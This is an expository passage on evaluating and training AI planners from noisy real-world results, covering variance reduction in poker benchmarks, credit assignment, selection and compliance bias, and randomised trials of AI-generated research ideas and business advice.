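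### Subtracting outside events

Instead of waiting for outside events to average out, developers can measure them and subtract their effect. Statisticians call a measurement used in this way a control variate. Let W be a measured event, such as a district's rainfall, and suppose that its average is known. The corrected result is

Y′ = Y − c · (W − average W).

For any constant c the correction averages zero, so Y′ has the same average as Y. As Kim and Sandholm (2026) show in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, the best choice of c is the covariance of Y and W divided by the variance of W, and it leaves

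Var(Y′) = (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between Y and W. Suppose that rainfall has a correlation of 0.8 with the total effect of outside events, u, and none with the other parts. Its correlation with the result is then about 0.66, and the correction lowers the variance from 93 to 52. The ministry now needs about 189 executions of each plan instead of 349. With a correlation of 0.5 it would need 286. A mediocre measurement thus helps rather little, and reaching 98 would require measuring everything outside that matters.

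Chance is relatively easy to correct for in poker, because everyone knows the probabilities of the cards. Without a correction, even a large loss can be hard to distinguish from bad luck. The program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet). Professionals regard this margin as huge, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016, *AIVAT*).

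AIVAT, Burch and colleagues' method, starts with a rough estimate of each game position's value. After each deal, it adds the average estimated value over all the cards that could have been dealt and subtracts the estimated value given the card that was dealt. This correction lowers the score after a lucky card and raises it after an unlucky one. It averages zero even if the position estimates are poor, because the card probabilities are exact. AIVAT applies the same correction to the random choices of any player whose strategy is known, and it averages over the private cards that this player might have held.

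In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, correcting for luck using a player's strategy and possible hands as well as the cards reduced the standard deviation per hand from 25.96 to 8.10 chips, so an evaluator needs less than a tenth as many hands. An older method that corrected only for the cards reduced it to 21.29, so most of the gain came from the extra information. Developers know how likely their planner was to write each plan, but nobody has comparable probabilities for what a health team might do.

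AIVAT is now a standard tool for testing language models at poker. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) uses it to score models against a strong poker program. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 ± 3 big blinds per 100 hands after the correction. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models against the same program, reports that AIVAT reduces variance about 30-fold, so 5,000 corrected hands are as informative as 150,000 raw ones. A hand costs about $0.07 to $0.30 in computing, according to *AV-AIVAT* (2026), so the correction cuts the cost of an equally informative test from roughly $10,500–45,000 to $350–1,500. *AV-AIVAT* adds a stopping rule that lets evaluators check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is sufficient, and claims a 74-fold reduction in cost.

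Kim and Sandholm found that such corrections can go badly wrong when someone chooses them after seeing the data. They took 10,000 hands from an experiment with the poker program Pluribus and fitted the position estimates to make the corrected scores vary as little as possible. Every player then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. When they fitted the estimates to a significance test instead, they could show that each player had won, and also that each had lost. They advise choosing the correction before looking at the results. Otherwise a ministry could wait for the results, then choose which floods and strikes to correct for so that its preferred plan looks good.

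The same paper weights corrected hands by how certain the position estimates are, which reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43%. This weighting can introduce some bias, which is a greater worry in training than in a one-off evaluation because the planner will adapt to it. Burch and colleagues make the related point that a poker player can't look better by changing their play to suit an unbiased estimator.

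### Baselines that include outside events

The baseline is the natural place for such a correction in training. In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) studied systems that depend partly on a process the agent can't influence, such as jobs arriving at a pair of servers. An agent may send a job to the right server and still get a poor result because a burst of large jobs comes next. Mao and colleagues therefore let the baseline depend on the whole sequence of later arrivals, z, as well as on what the agent observed, x.

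The agent couldn't know z when it acted, but the developers know it by the time they compute the update. They can use it in the baseline because z is independent of the action, given x, so subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, as with an ordinary baseline. In the server example, this baseline reduced the variance of the updates 50-fold compared with an ordinary one, and the trained agent's reward in tests was 33% higher. In simulated robot tasks, the reward in tests was up to three times as high.

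These gains depended on repeating the same outside events. Mao and colleagues ran the agent several times with one sequence of arrivals to learn what result to expect from that sequence. The ministry can't repeat a rainy season, so it would have to estimate the expected result from other districts and years with similar rainfall, which would make its baseline less accurate.

*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, by Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), describes how to remove the part of the reward that the agent cannot affect. In their example, a mobile phone network's performance depends on both its settings and how many customers are calling. They define a variable as exogenous if its next value depends on its own current value and on nothing the agent does or affects. If the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a remainder,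 a policy that is optimal for the remainder is also optimal for the full reward. The agent still observes the exogenous variables and can respond to them.

Removing the exogenous part doesn't always reduce the noise. Dietterich and colleagues bound the number of trials needed to estimate a policy's value by a quantity proportional to the variance of the results. Removal lowers this bound only if

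Var(outside part) > −2 · Cov(outside part, remainder).

The condition fails when the two parts tend to cancel. In the vaccination example, the outside part has variance 64 and the remainder 29, so their correlation would have to be below about −0.74 for that to happen, which seems unlikely. The assumption that the parts add up is a more serious problem. A flood can ruin one plan and barely affect another, so its effect isn't a separate term in the sum.

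Maran, Salaorni and Restelli extend this line of work in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026). They prove that when part of the environment is exogenous, the main terms in the bound on an agent's losses during learning depend only on the number of exogenous states, and that no algorithm can do better in this respect. They also found substantial data savings in experiments, including some modelled on real systems.

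### Learning what was luck

These methods need someone to say which events were outside the agent's control. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, try to learn the division from data. They treat the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature. Leaving out discounting, their equation is

result = average result + effects of the agent's actions + effects of nature's moves.

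The effect of a chance event is the expected result after it, minus the average expected result over all the events that could have happened at that point. Suppose a district's expected rise at the end of March is 8 points, averaged over everything that could happen in April. If a flood in April lowers the expected rise to 5 points, the flood counts as −3 points of luck.

Their method learns these effects together with a model of how likely nature's moves are. If it were applied to a planner that acts once, at the start of the year, it would count everything the health team does as nature's moves. The equation separates the planner's effect from everything else, but separating the team's effect from the weather's takes more information.

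*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses as its main example Alice, who plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. An ordinary baseline is calculated before the match for a teammate of average ability, so training reinforces Alice's mistakes. Once the match has shown how good Megan is, the baseline can be adjusted for her ability, because Alice's play didn't affect that ability.

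The algorithm has to find such information itself. One network summarises what happened during and after an action, and is trained to make the summary predict the result. A second network is trained to predict the action from the summary, and the first is penalised more when that prediction is more accurate. The penalty should remove information about the action from the summary and leave information about luck.

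Mesnard and colleagues tested this on a task where an agent must match a number for a noisy reward. Adding noise caused ordinary training to fail but barely affected the new method. With very little noise, though, the new method did worse than ordinary training, because its summary still contained traces of the action and so it attributed some of the agent's own effect to chance. When they weakened the penalty on these traces, performance dropped sharply. In the extreme case, the baseline explains the entire result, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing.

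In another test, an agent could pick up a key in the first room and use it to open a door in the third, which earned one point. In between, it collected ten apples, each worth 1 point in some episodes and 10 in others, so the value of the key was hard to detect. Ordinary training took around 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, and the new method learned much faster. A year-long plan resembles this task because a small early decision may matter at the end, while larger events dominate the total. But training for 3 billion steps, or even a small fraction of that, is possible only in simulation.

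*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) argues that earlier methods, including this one, still confuse skill with luck. In the paper's test case, the first action leads either to a branch where the last action determines the reward or to one where a coin toss does. A sound method should give the last action no credit on the coin-toss branch and the first action more credit for leading to the other branch. None of the prominent existing methods the paper tried did both.

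Their own method replaces some of the agent's actions with ones it might typically have taken and compares the results. It reuses the original chance events wherever the replay still matches what happened, and draws new ones where it doesn't. It then averages each action's contribution over many combinations of replaced actions. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The method assigned credit correctly in the test case and learned faster than earlier methods in small artificial environments. To use it for a vaccination plan, the developers would need a simulator of the district good enough to show what would have happened under a different plan. With such a simulator, they could evaluate plans without waiting for the year's result.

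### Noisy rewards from financial markets

Stock picking is closer to planning in the real world, because nobody knows the odds. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to choose shares from daily news and graded it on the shares' returns over the next ten days. They treat a return as the value justified by the model's reasoning plus random noise. They say a model trained on returns alone memorises shares that did well in the training period and invents reasons for buying them.

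They remove some of the noise by subtracting the return of a market index and comparing eight answers to the same day's news. This works better for shares than it would for districts, because prices show what all eight portfolios would have earned in the same market.

The remaining noise is large, so *Trade-R1* also has a second language model give a score s, from 0 to 1, for how well the evidence, the reasoning and the decision fit together. One version of the reward multiplies gains by 0.5 + s and losses by 2 − s, so when the reasoning is judged worst (s = 0), a gain counts half and a loss counts double. Sun and colleagues report that this version reduced the invented reasons and carried over best from Chinese to American shares.

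As a side effect, the rule gives riskier choices a higher average reward whenever the reasoning score is above 0.75. At a perfect score, gains count 1.5 times and losses once, so a choice whose return is pure noise with standard deviation σ earns an average reward of about 0.2σ, although its average return is zero. Developers who adopted this rule for plans would favour well-argued gambles. The other version in *Trade-R1* adds the score to the result as a separate term. This avoids the problem, but the planner can then earn reward for good arguments whatever the plan achieves.

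### Events that the plan affects or should anticipate

All of these corrections require that the plan doesn't influence the event. Rainfall meets this condition, but the number of days clinics closed for flooding does not, because it depends on where the plan put them. If the developers subtract the effect of closures, a plan that places clinics on a flood plain gets the same grade as one that places them on a hill. Measles outbreaks are only partly chance, because a plan that vaccinates more children early in the year makes them less likely. Subtracting their effect would remove credit for part of what the plan achieved.

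A plan may affect the consequences of an event it cannot control. Suppose half of all years are dry and half are rainy, and the planner writes two plans equally often.

| Rise in coverage, points | Dry year | Rainy year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, open-air clinics | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Plan B, indoor clinics | 11 | 9 | 10 |

A baseline that depends on the weather is the average of both plans in that kind of year, 11.5 points when it is dry and 6.5 when it rains. Plan B scores 0.5 below the baseline in dry years and 2.5 above it in rainy ones, so its average advantage is +1, while plan A's is −1. The 2-point gap between them is the true difference in quality. The baseline removes the effect of rain on plans in general but keeps B's advantage in coping with it. Mao and colleagues saw this in one of their robot tasks, where a simulated walker in random wind learned to lean into a headwind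 even though the baseline took the wind into account.

Adding back the points that each district lost to the rain would be a mistake. Plan A lost 8 points and plan B lost 2, so this adjustment would give A 12 points and B 11 in every year, and training would favour the plan that ignores the weather. The adjustment may well appeal to a ministry because it seems fair to the districts that suffered most. The correct baseline also has a weakness, because it compares plans only with others that the planner writes. If every plan uses open-air clinics, the baseline for rainy years is 4 points and no plan does worse than expected, so training won't favour indoor clinics until the planner happens to write a plan that uses them.

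## When executors and plans are not matched at random

Assigning plans to teams by lottery turns differences between teams into noise. Without a lottery, strong teams may carry out some plans more often than others, which consistently raises those plans' results. Suppose that strong teams meet their vaccination target 70% of the time with plan A and 75% with plan B, while weak teams meet it 30% of the time with A and 35% with B. Plan B is 5 percentage points better for every team, but most of the strong teams carry out A.

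| | Strong teams | Weak teams | All results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 70% (80 teams) | 30% (20 teams) | 62% |
| Plan B | 75% (20 teams) | 35% (80 teams) | 43% |

Plan A is 5 points worse than plan B but looks 19 points better because of who carried out the plans. Strong teams make up 80% of A's teams and 20% of B's, and they succeed 40 points more often than weak ones, so the mix of teams adds 0.6 × 40 = 24 points to A's apparent lead.

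More data doesn't correct the estimate, because the mix of teams stays the same. It only makes the developers much more certain of a wrong answer. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about 5 to 33 points with 100 teams per plan, and from 17.6 to 20.4 points with 10,000.

The training signal has the same fault. Random noise cancels in the REINFORCE update, but a lasting difference in who carries out each plan does not. If h̄(P) is the average strength of the teams that carry out plan P, and it differs between plans, team strength contributes

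average of h̄(P) · ∇ log π(P | x)

to the update, which is generally not zero. It pushes the planner towards whatever strong teams tend to carry out. A larger batch of results reduces the scatter around this push but not the push itself.

The exception is a planner that draws each plan at random from its own probabilities, π(P | x), because this randomizes plans among districts with the same description x. Suppose that x states the team's strength, and the planner writes A for 80% of strong teams and 20% of weak ones. The pooled results are still 62% for A and 43% for B. But the update uses the planner's probabilities for each kind of team, so it reflects the comparison of A with B among strong teams (70% against 75%) and among weak teams (30% against 35%), and on average it favours B. The problem arises when people decide which plan goes ahead after the planner has written it, for reasons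 that x doesn't contain, or when developers train on old records without knowing how the plans were chosen.

### How strong teams end up with certain plans

The simplest way matching becomes non-random is that able teams choose for themselves. Jones, Molitor and Reif, in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, offered a wellness programme to 3,300 randomly chosen employees of the University of Illinois and excluded 1,534 others. Of those who got the offer, 56% completed the first step, a health screening and a questionnaire. Before the programme began, these participants had spent $1,384 a year less on medical care than the employees who turned it down and were more likely to have taken part in local running events, but they had also taken more sick leave. Self-selection could therefore make the programme look good for medical costs and bad for attendance.

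Results can also be missing because teams refuse the plan they are offered. Suppose the ministry offers plans A and B by lottery. A is the worse plan, and it is so long that weak teams refuse it. A's record is then 70%, all from strong teams, while B's is 55%, from strong and weak teams equally. A leads by 15 points even though the lottery was fair. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives a common example of this mistake, which is to estimate the effect of education on wages using only people who have jobs, although education affects who gets a job.

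Research papers leave out plans in a similar way. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, point out that a published paper omits failed attempts and rarely presents the idea the project started with. Developers who trained a planner on published results would have no grades for abandoned ideas. They would also be grading ideas that researchers had already revised based on early experiments, whereas a new plan has had no such revision.

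Executors may try harder with plans they believe in. Assigning plans by lottery equalises the teams but doesn't prevent this, because a team forms its opinion of a plan after the draw. If a team works harder because it has heard that plan A did best last year, the extra effort is not evidence of A's merits. Hiding a plan's record and author from the team removes that influence. If the team works harder because the plan explains clearly why each step matters, the extra effort is part of the plan's effect, and hiding the author doesn't remove it.

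Managers can also favor a plan through its budget. Suppose they consider A more promising and give its districts an extra vehicle, which raises strong teams' success rate with A from 70% to 80%, compared with 75% for B. A then looks better even if the teams are equally strong and the plans were assigned by lottery. This seems to confirm the managers' opinion, so they may give A even more vehicles next year. The ministry can avoid this by fixing each district's budget before the lottery. If a plan includes the vehicle, the evaluation should count both the vehicle's benefit and its cost.

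### Correcting for recorded differences

If the ministry has recorded which teams are strong, it can compare the plans separately among strong and weak teams, then average each plan's results over the same mix of teams. With equal numbers of strong and weak teams, A scores 50% and B 55%, which is correct. The method works here because team strength is the only thing that affects both the choice of plan and the result.

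Online advertising provides a demanding test of such corrections. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, took 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook, with about 7.9 billion observations in total. They ignored the randomised control groups and tried to recover the same effects by comparing users who saw an advert with users who were eligible but didn't see it. To make the two groups comparable, they used more than 5,000 recorded features of each user.

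One method matched users by their estimated probability of seeing the advert. The other, double machine learning, used flexible models to predict who saw the advert and who bought, then estimated the advert's effect from what those predictions left unexplained. In the experiments, the median increase was 29% for early steps such as viewing a page, 18% for intermediate steps such as putting something in a basket, and 5% for late steps such as buying. The corresponding medians were 83%, 58% and 24% with double machine learning, and 173%, 176% and 64% with matching.

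Both methods did better in experiments with more users, but Gordon and colleagues think the main problem was the data rather than the models. Facebook decides who sees an advert through an auction each time there is a space to fill. It typically doesn't keep the details of each auction, and even billions of records about users can't replace that information.

Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) cites a comparison of medical studies from 1985 to 1998, which found little evidence that studies without randomisation gave larger effects than randomised trials, or qualitatively different ones. This suggests that corrections for non-random assignment can work when researchers know and record the reasons for a choice. A district manager's reasons for preferring a plan are probably harder to record, since they may include ambition, office politics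 and a private opinion of the staff.

### A randomised trial of AI-written research ideas

Random assignment requires no such records. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) used it to compare research ideas written by experts with ideas written by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models and came from an earlier study, in which expert reviewers had rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones.

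The executors were researchers in the field, and each chose preferred topics from a list of seven. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each of them a human or AI idea from those topics, so that they could work on something they knew but couldn't pick the most promising ideas. The source of each idea was hidden from both executors and reviewers. The executors had three months and received $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. The 43 who finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, spent an average of 103 hours and handed in their code and a short paper. 58 experts wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

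The executors could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They listed every change they wanted, and the researchers checked the lists. Human ideas needed 2.9 changes on average and AI ideas 3.1. The trial thus tested the ideas when executors followed them closely, and it can't show what the results would have been if the executors had been free to change the ideas as they liked.

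| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points on each of the four measures between the review of the written idea and the review of the finished project. The human ideas' overall score fell by 0.6 points, and their other three scores hardly changed. The drop was significantly larger for the AI ideas on every measure.

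After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant when each idea counted once. When all 181 reviews are treated as independent, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and the overall score. Counting each idea once is the better method because everyone who reviews a project is judging the same idea carried out by the same person, and one capable executor can raise all of its scores. The trial is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

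Poor execution doesn't seem to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell. Reviewers' ratings of how faithfully each project followed its idea averaged 6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas. Code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both. With only 43 projects, random assignment still left some differences between the two groups. Executors spent about 113 hours on a human idea and 94 on an AI idea, though those with AI ideas reported knowing the topic slightly better.

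Part of the fall came from ideas that were hard to execute as written. Six AI ideas called for human judges to rate the output of language models, and the executors replaced the judges with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one case, reviewers of the written idea had found the human ratings exciting, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised their absence. Leaving out all six ideas didn't change the conclusions. The fall came mostly from the second set of reviewers having more to judge. They could see whether the method worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the first reviewers had overlooked.

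Dropout is a possible weakness of the study. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 didn't finish, and Si and colleagues attribute 22 of these cases to personal reasons. In the other case, the idea was so vague that the executor had to invent parts of the method, so the study team ended the project and excluded it. One exclusion can't have changed the averages much, but excluding such cases when training a planner would be a mistake, because a planner graded only on completed projects isn't penalized for writing plans that nobody can use.

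Si and colleagues suggest that developers could use the results of executed ideas as rewards in reinforcement learning. At the trial's rates, one result costs about $2,660 for the executor's pay and about $200 for reviews, excluding computing. Since each idea had a single executor, its score also reflects that person's skill and luck. The trial could show how AI ideas compared with human ideas on average, but not which of the 24 AI ideas were good. Scores given to the written ideas are a poor substitute, because most were only weakly correlated with the scores after execution. For AI ideas, the correlation between excitement scores before and after execution was moderately negative.

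### AI advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

An average effect can also hide large differences between executors. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya and surveyed them three times about their revenues and profits. They then randomly gave about half of them an assistant, built on the language model GPT-4, that answered questions over WhatsApp. They gave the others standard business guides, which people rarely use, to ensure that everyone got some kind of help. They measured the results with four more surveys over the next two months.

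On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses with below-median performance before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. The 2024 version put the decline among the weaker businesses at about 8%.

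The loss is better established than the gain. In the appendix to the published version, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the gain, or 0.09 after correcting for testing several effects, so the gain isn't significant at the 5% level. The corrected p-value is 0.02 for both the loss and the difference between the two groups. The gain and the loss each come from a fair comparison within one kind of executor, because the researchers grouped businesses by performance recorded before the assistant arrived and balanced the random assignment on that measure.

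The stronger and weaker businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they used it differently. Otis and colleagues trained a model to tell the two groups apart from their questions, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Weaker businesses that had the assistant were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention advertising or cutting prices. Stronger businesses more often described changes specific to their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

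This explanation has less support than the effects. The entrepreneurs chose which suggestions to follow, and the average user received about two dozen. Comparing businesses that cut prices with businesses that didn't would therefore run into the original problem of self-selection. According to Columbia Business School, co-author David Holtz concludes that people need their own expertise to benefit from AI advice, and points to some evidence that human coaches can help fill the gap.

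Otis and colleagues had better evidence on whether the advice changed behaviour, because the assistant knew nothing about a business owner except the messages it received. An owner's skill could affect the advice only through those messages, so comparing owners who sent similar messages removes that influence. With this correction, a word that appeared in the advice was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in the owner's later description of changes to the business, compared with 4.2 points without it. Developers can use the same argument for a planner if they keep a complete record of what it was told about each district. The argument does not cover how people's actions then affect profits.

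### Plans assigned and plans followed

Random assignment determines which plan a team receives, but the team then decides whether to follow it. Suppose A is the usual plan and the ministry asks a randomly chosen half of the districts to switch to B. Half of the teams in each group are strong. Among the teams asked, 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones switch, and no other team uses B.

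Among the districts that were asked, teams that switched succeed 67% of the time, and teams that didn't switch succeed 38% of the time. This 29-point difference is almost six times B's true effect of 5 points, because most of the teams that switched are strong. The teams that switched also succeed 17 points more often than all the districts in the other group, which succeed 50% of the time, so this comparison still overstates B's effect.

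The alternative is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as the lottery assigned them, whatever the teams did afterwards. The districts the ministry asked to switch succeed 52.5% of the time, so the effect of asking is 2.5 points. This is less than 5 points because only half of the teams complied.

The Illinois wellness trial shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Participants visited the campus gym 7.4 times a year, according to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, and 9.2% of them took part in a running event, against 3.3% of non-participants. But everyone offered the programme, whether or not they participated, averaged 5.8 gym visits, against 5.9 in the control group. In the two randomised groups, 6.5% and 6% took part in a running event. Jones and colleagues found no significant effect on 40 of the 42 outcomes they examined in the first year.

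In the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project, a heart disease trial from the 1960s and 1970s, five-year survival was 10.9 percentage points higher among men who took most of their pills than among men who didn't. Since the pills had no active ingredient, the gap presumably came from other differences between the two kinds of men. Comparing the men by assigned treatment shows little difference between the drug clofibrate and the placebo. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* puts five-year mortality at 20.0% with the drug and 20.9% with the placebo, although about a third of the men in each group took less than 80% of their pills.

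The comparison by assignment is usually the right one for training a planner that will keep writing for the same kinds of team, because plan quality includes what happens when teams ignore the plan. A district that refuses or abandons its plan should stay in the data with its actual result. Otherwise a planner could improve its record by writing plans that only strong teams accept.

Sometimes the developers want to know what the plan does when a team follows it. The lottery can help here too, as what statisticians call an instrument, meaning something that changes whether teams follow a plan but has no other connection to the result. The estimate is

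effect of following = (difference in results by assignment) / (difference in the share that follows).

In the example this gives 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 points, which is correct, and the ministry doesn't need to know which teams are strong. Jones and colleagues used the offer of the wellness programme in this way. Their 99% confidence interval for the effect on medical spending excluded the estimate they got by comparing participants with non-participants, even though that estimate agreed with earlier studies that made the same comparison.

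The method depends on assumptions that a plan can easily break. Being asked to use B must not affect teams that don't follow it. If those teams waste a month preparing for B before giving up, and this lowers their scores by 2 points, the effect of asking falls to 1.5 points and the estimate to 3. There must also be no teams that would follow B only if they weren't asked to. The estimate applies only to teams that follow the plan because they were asked to, most of which are strong in this example. If B helped weak teams less, the estimate of 5 points would be too high for them.

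Low take-up also makes the estimate very noisy. If only 10% of teams follow the plan, dividing by 0.1 makes any chance difference between the groups ten times as large. Most plans have many steps, so a team that follows 60% of the steps can't be classified simply as following the plan or ignoring it.

### Why adjusting for execution can mislead

Comparing only districts that executed their plans equally well has the same flaw as a baseline that corrects for effort, because the plan affects execution. It can also mislead because other things, such as a team's strength, affect both execution and the result. Suppose the ministry assigns a short plan and a long plan by lottery, and half of the teams that get each plan are strong. Every team executes the short plan well, but only strong teams execute the long one well. With poor execution, strong teams succeed 70% of the time and weak teams 30%.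 Good execution adds 10 percentage points with either plan.

| | Strong teams | Weak teams | All teams | Well-executed plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short plan | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Long plan | 80% | 30% | 55% | 80% |

The lottery correctly shows that the short plan is 5 points better. But among districts that executed their plan well, the long plan appears 20 points better. This comparison leaves out the short plan's only advantage, which is that it is easier to execute. Leaving that out would by itself make the plans appear tied. The other 20 points arise because selecting districts by execution undoes the balance between teams that the lottery created. Every team that executed the long plan well is strong, but only half of those that executed the short plan well are.

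A planner trained on this comparison would learn to write plans that only strong teams can carry out. Dividing each result by an execution score, or excusing the planner whenever adherence was low, carries the same risk. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) notes both errors and calls the second collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and selecting on it creates an association between causes that were unrelated. Here the collider is adherence, and its causes are the plan's length and the team's strength.

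The error is an old one in medicine. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* discusses a treatment that makes kidney failure less common. Comparing heart attacks among only the patients whose kidneys fail is misleading even in a randomised trial, because patients whose kidneys fail despite the treatment differ from those whose kidneys fail without it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing plans at the same observed level of execution generally has no causal meaning unless each team would have executed equally well under either plan.

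Si and colleagues were right to report faithfulness and code quality next to the scores without correcting the scores for them. The same goes for the hours executors spent. If AI ideas took fewer hours because they were simpler, correcting for hours would have removed part of the ideas' effect on the scores.

Adjusting for execution can be legitimate when the question is what a plan would achieve if everyone carried it out well, but it requires far more data. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, tried to account for the survival gap between men who took their placebo pills and men who didn't. They used 39 measurements taken at the start, most of which were repeated at visits every four months for five years. They gave more weight to men whose adherence was unusual for someone with their history, so that the two groups became comparable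 in everything on record.

Their earlier analysis had cut the gap from 10.9 points to 2.5. The new estimates ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 points, which suggests that analysts can adjust for adherence when the records are detailed enough. But the confidence interval around the lowest estimate ran from −12.2 to 10.7, so the data don't rule out a sizeable remaining gap. Because the pills were placebos, the researchers also knew that the right answer was close to zero, a check that a ministry won't have.

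Another approach is to sort teams by how they would execute under each plan. *Causal Inference* (2017) calls this principal stratification and traces its development to papers from 1996 and 2002. In the example, teams that would execute both plans well succeed 80% of the time with either. Teams that would execute only the short plan well succeed 40% of the time with it and 30% with the long one. These comparisons are fair because the sorting doesn't depend on which plan a team received. But the ministry sees each team with only one plan, so when a team executes the short plan well, the ministry can't tell whether that team would also have executed the long one well. It has to infer the team's group from what it knew about the team before the plan arrived.

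## Estimating the executor's share of the result

Before a plan arrives, a ministry may already know how well the team carried out earlier plans. If many executors each carry out many plans, evaluators can use the overlap between their records to estimate each executor's skill and each plan's quality together. Developers who use AI agents as executors can also run the same agent on the same task repeatedly, with and without the plan.

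### Skill estimated from many plans

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, built Planorama, an interface in which people answer questions by following AI-written plans. Half of its 300 questions are maths problems and half are trivia questions that require several facts. Language models wrote two plans for each question, listing the steps without giving away any answers. The software chose one plan at random and showed it one step at a time, and the user had three minutes and either a calculator or a web search. In total, 126 users carried out the 600 plans 4,388 times. The researchers recorded whether the user's first answer was right and how long it took.

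Each plan had fewer than ten executions on average, so a poor plan could easily look good because strong users happened to get it. Giving one user both plans would not work, because after the first attempt the user knows the answer. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each exam question from the same set of answers. Its formula is

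probability of success = sigmoid(γ(θ − β)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Here θ stands for the user's skill, and β for the difficulty of answering a particular question with a particular plan. When the two are equal, the user succeeds half the time. The discrimination, γ, is how sharply success depends on skill. A companion formula does the same for the time users took on questions they got right.

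The difficulty β depends on both the question and the plan, so between two plans for the same question, the one with the lower β is more helpful. Suppose γ is 1 for both plans. Users with a skill of 1 get the first plan and succeed 73% of the time, while users with a skill of −1 get the second and succeed 50% of the time. The estimated difficulty is then 0 for the first plan and −1 for the second. Users of average skill (0) would succeed 50% of the time with the first plan and 73% with the second, so the second plan is better despite its lower raw success rate.

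The model estimates a user's skill from all the questions that user tried, about 35 on average. Skill here means what the user brings to every plan. If a plan's clear instructions make most people work more carefully, the model estimates a lower difficulty for that plan, so the plan still gets credit for its effect on execution.

Difficulty alone does not fully describe how helpful a plan is when plans differ in discrimination (γ). Suppose one plan has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, and another has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 0.5. The first plan ranks as more helpful because its difficulty is lower. A user with a skill of 1 succeeds more often with the first plan (88% against 56%), but a user with a skill of −1 succeeds more often with the second (32% against 12%), so the better plan depends on who executes it. In Planorama, plans with high discrimination tended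 to be longer in maths and to have unconventional or complicated steps in trivia.

Planorama assigned plans at random, so differences in executors' skill add noise to the comparison but don't bias it. Modelling those differences makes the comparison more precise. The study's main conclusions were the same with plain averages.

### Why helpful plans are hard to recognise

Collecting thousands of human executions is slow, so developers usually rely on faster signals, such as asking people which plan they prefer. Balepur and colleagues tested how often these signals identified the plan that helped users more.

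| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's judgement | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Results of an AI agent following the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

Every signal was right less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences, did about as badly as the people.

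Part of the shortfall probably comes from the measure of helpfulness. Suppose users succeed 90% of the time with one plan and 80% with another, and eight users try each. The better plan then has the higher success rate only about 71% of the time, counting a tie as half, so even a perfect judge would appear wrong in about 29% of cases. Planorama's measure also uses the time taken, which should make it more precise, but an agreement of 63% may still understate how much better the judgments are than guessing.

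Separate evidence supports the finding about preferences. Many users said which of two plans they expected to help more, then received one of them at random. They did about as well with the plan they had preferred as with the other.

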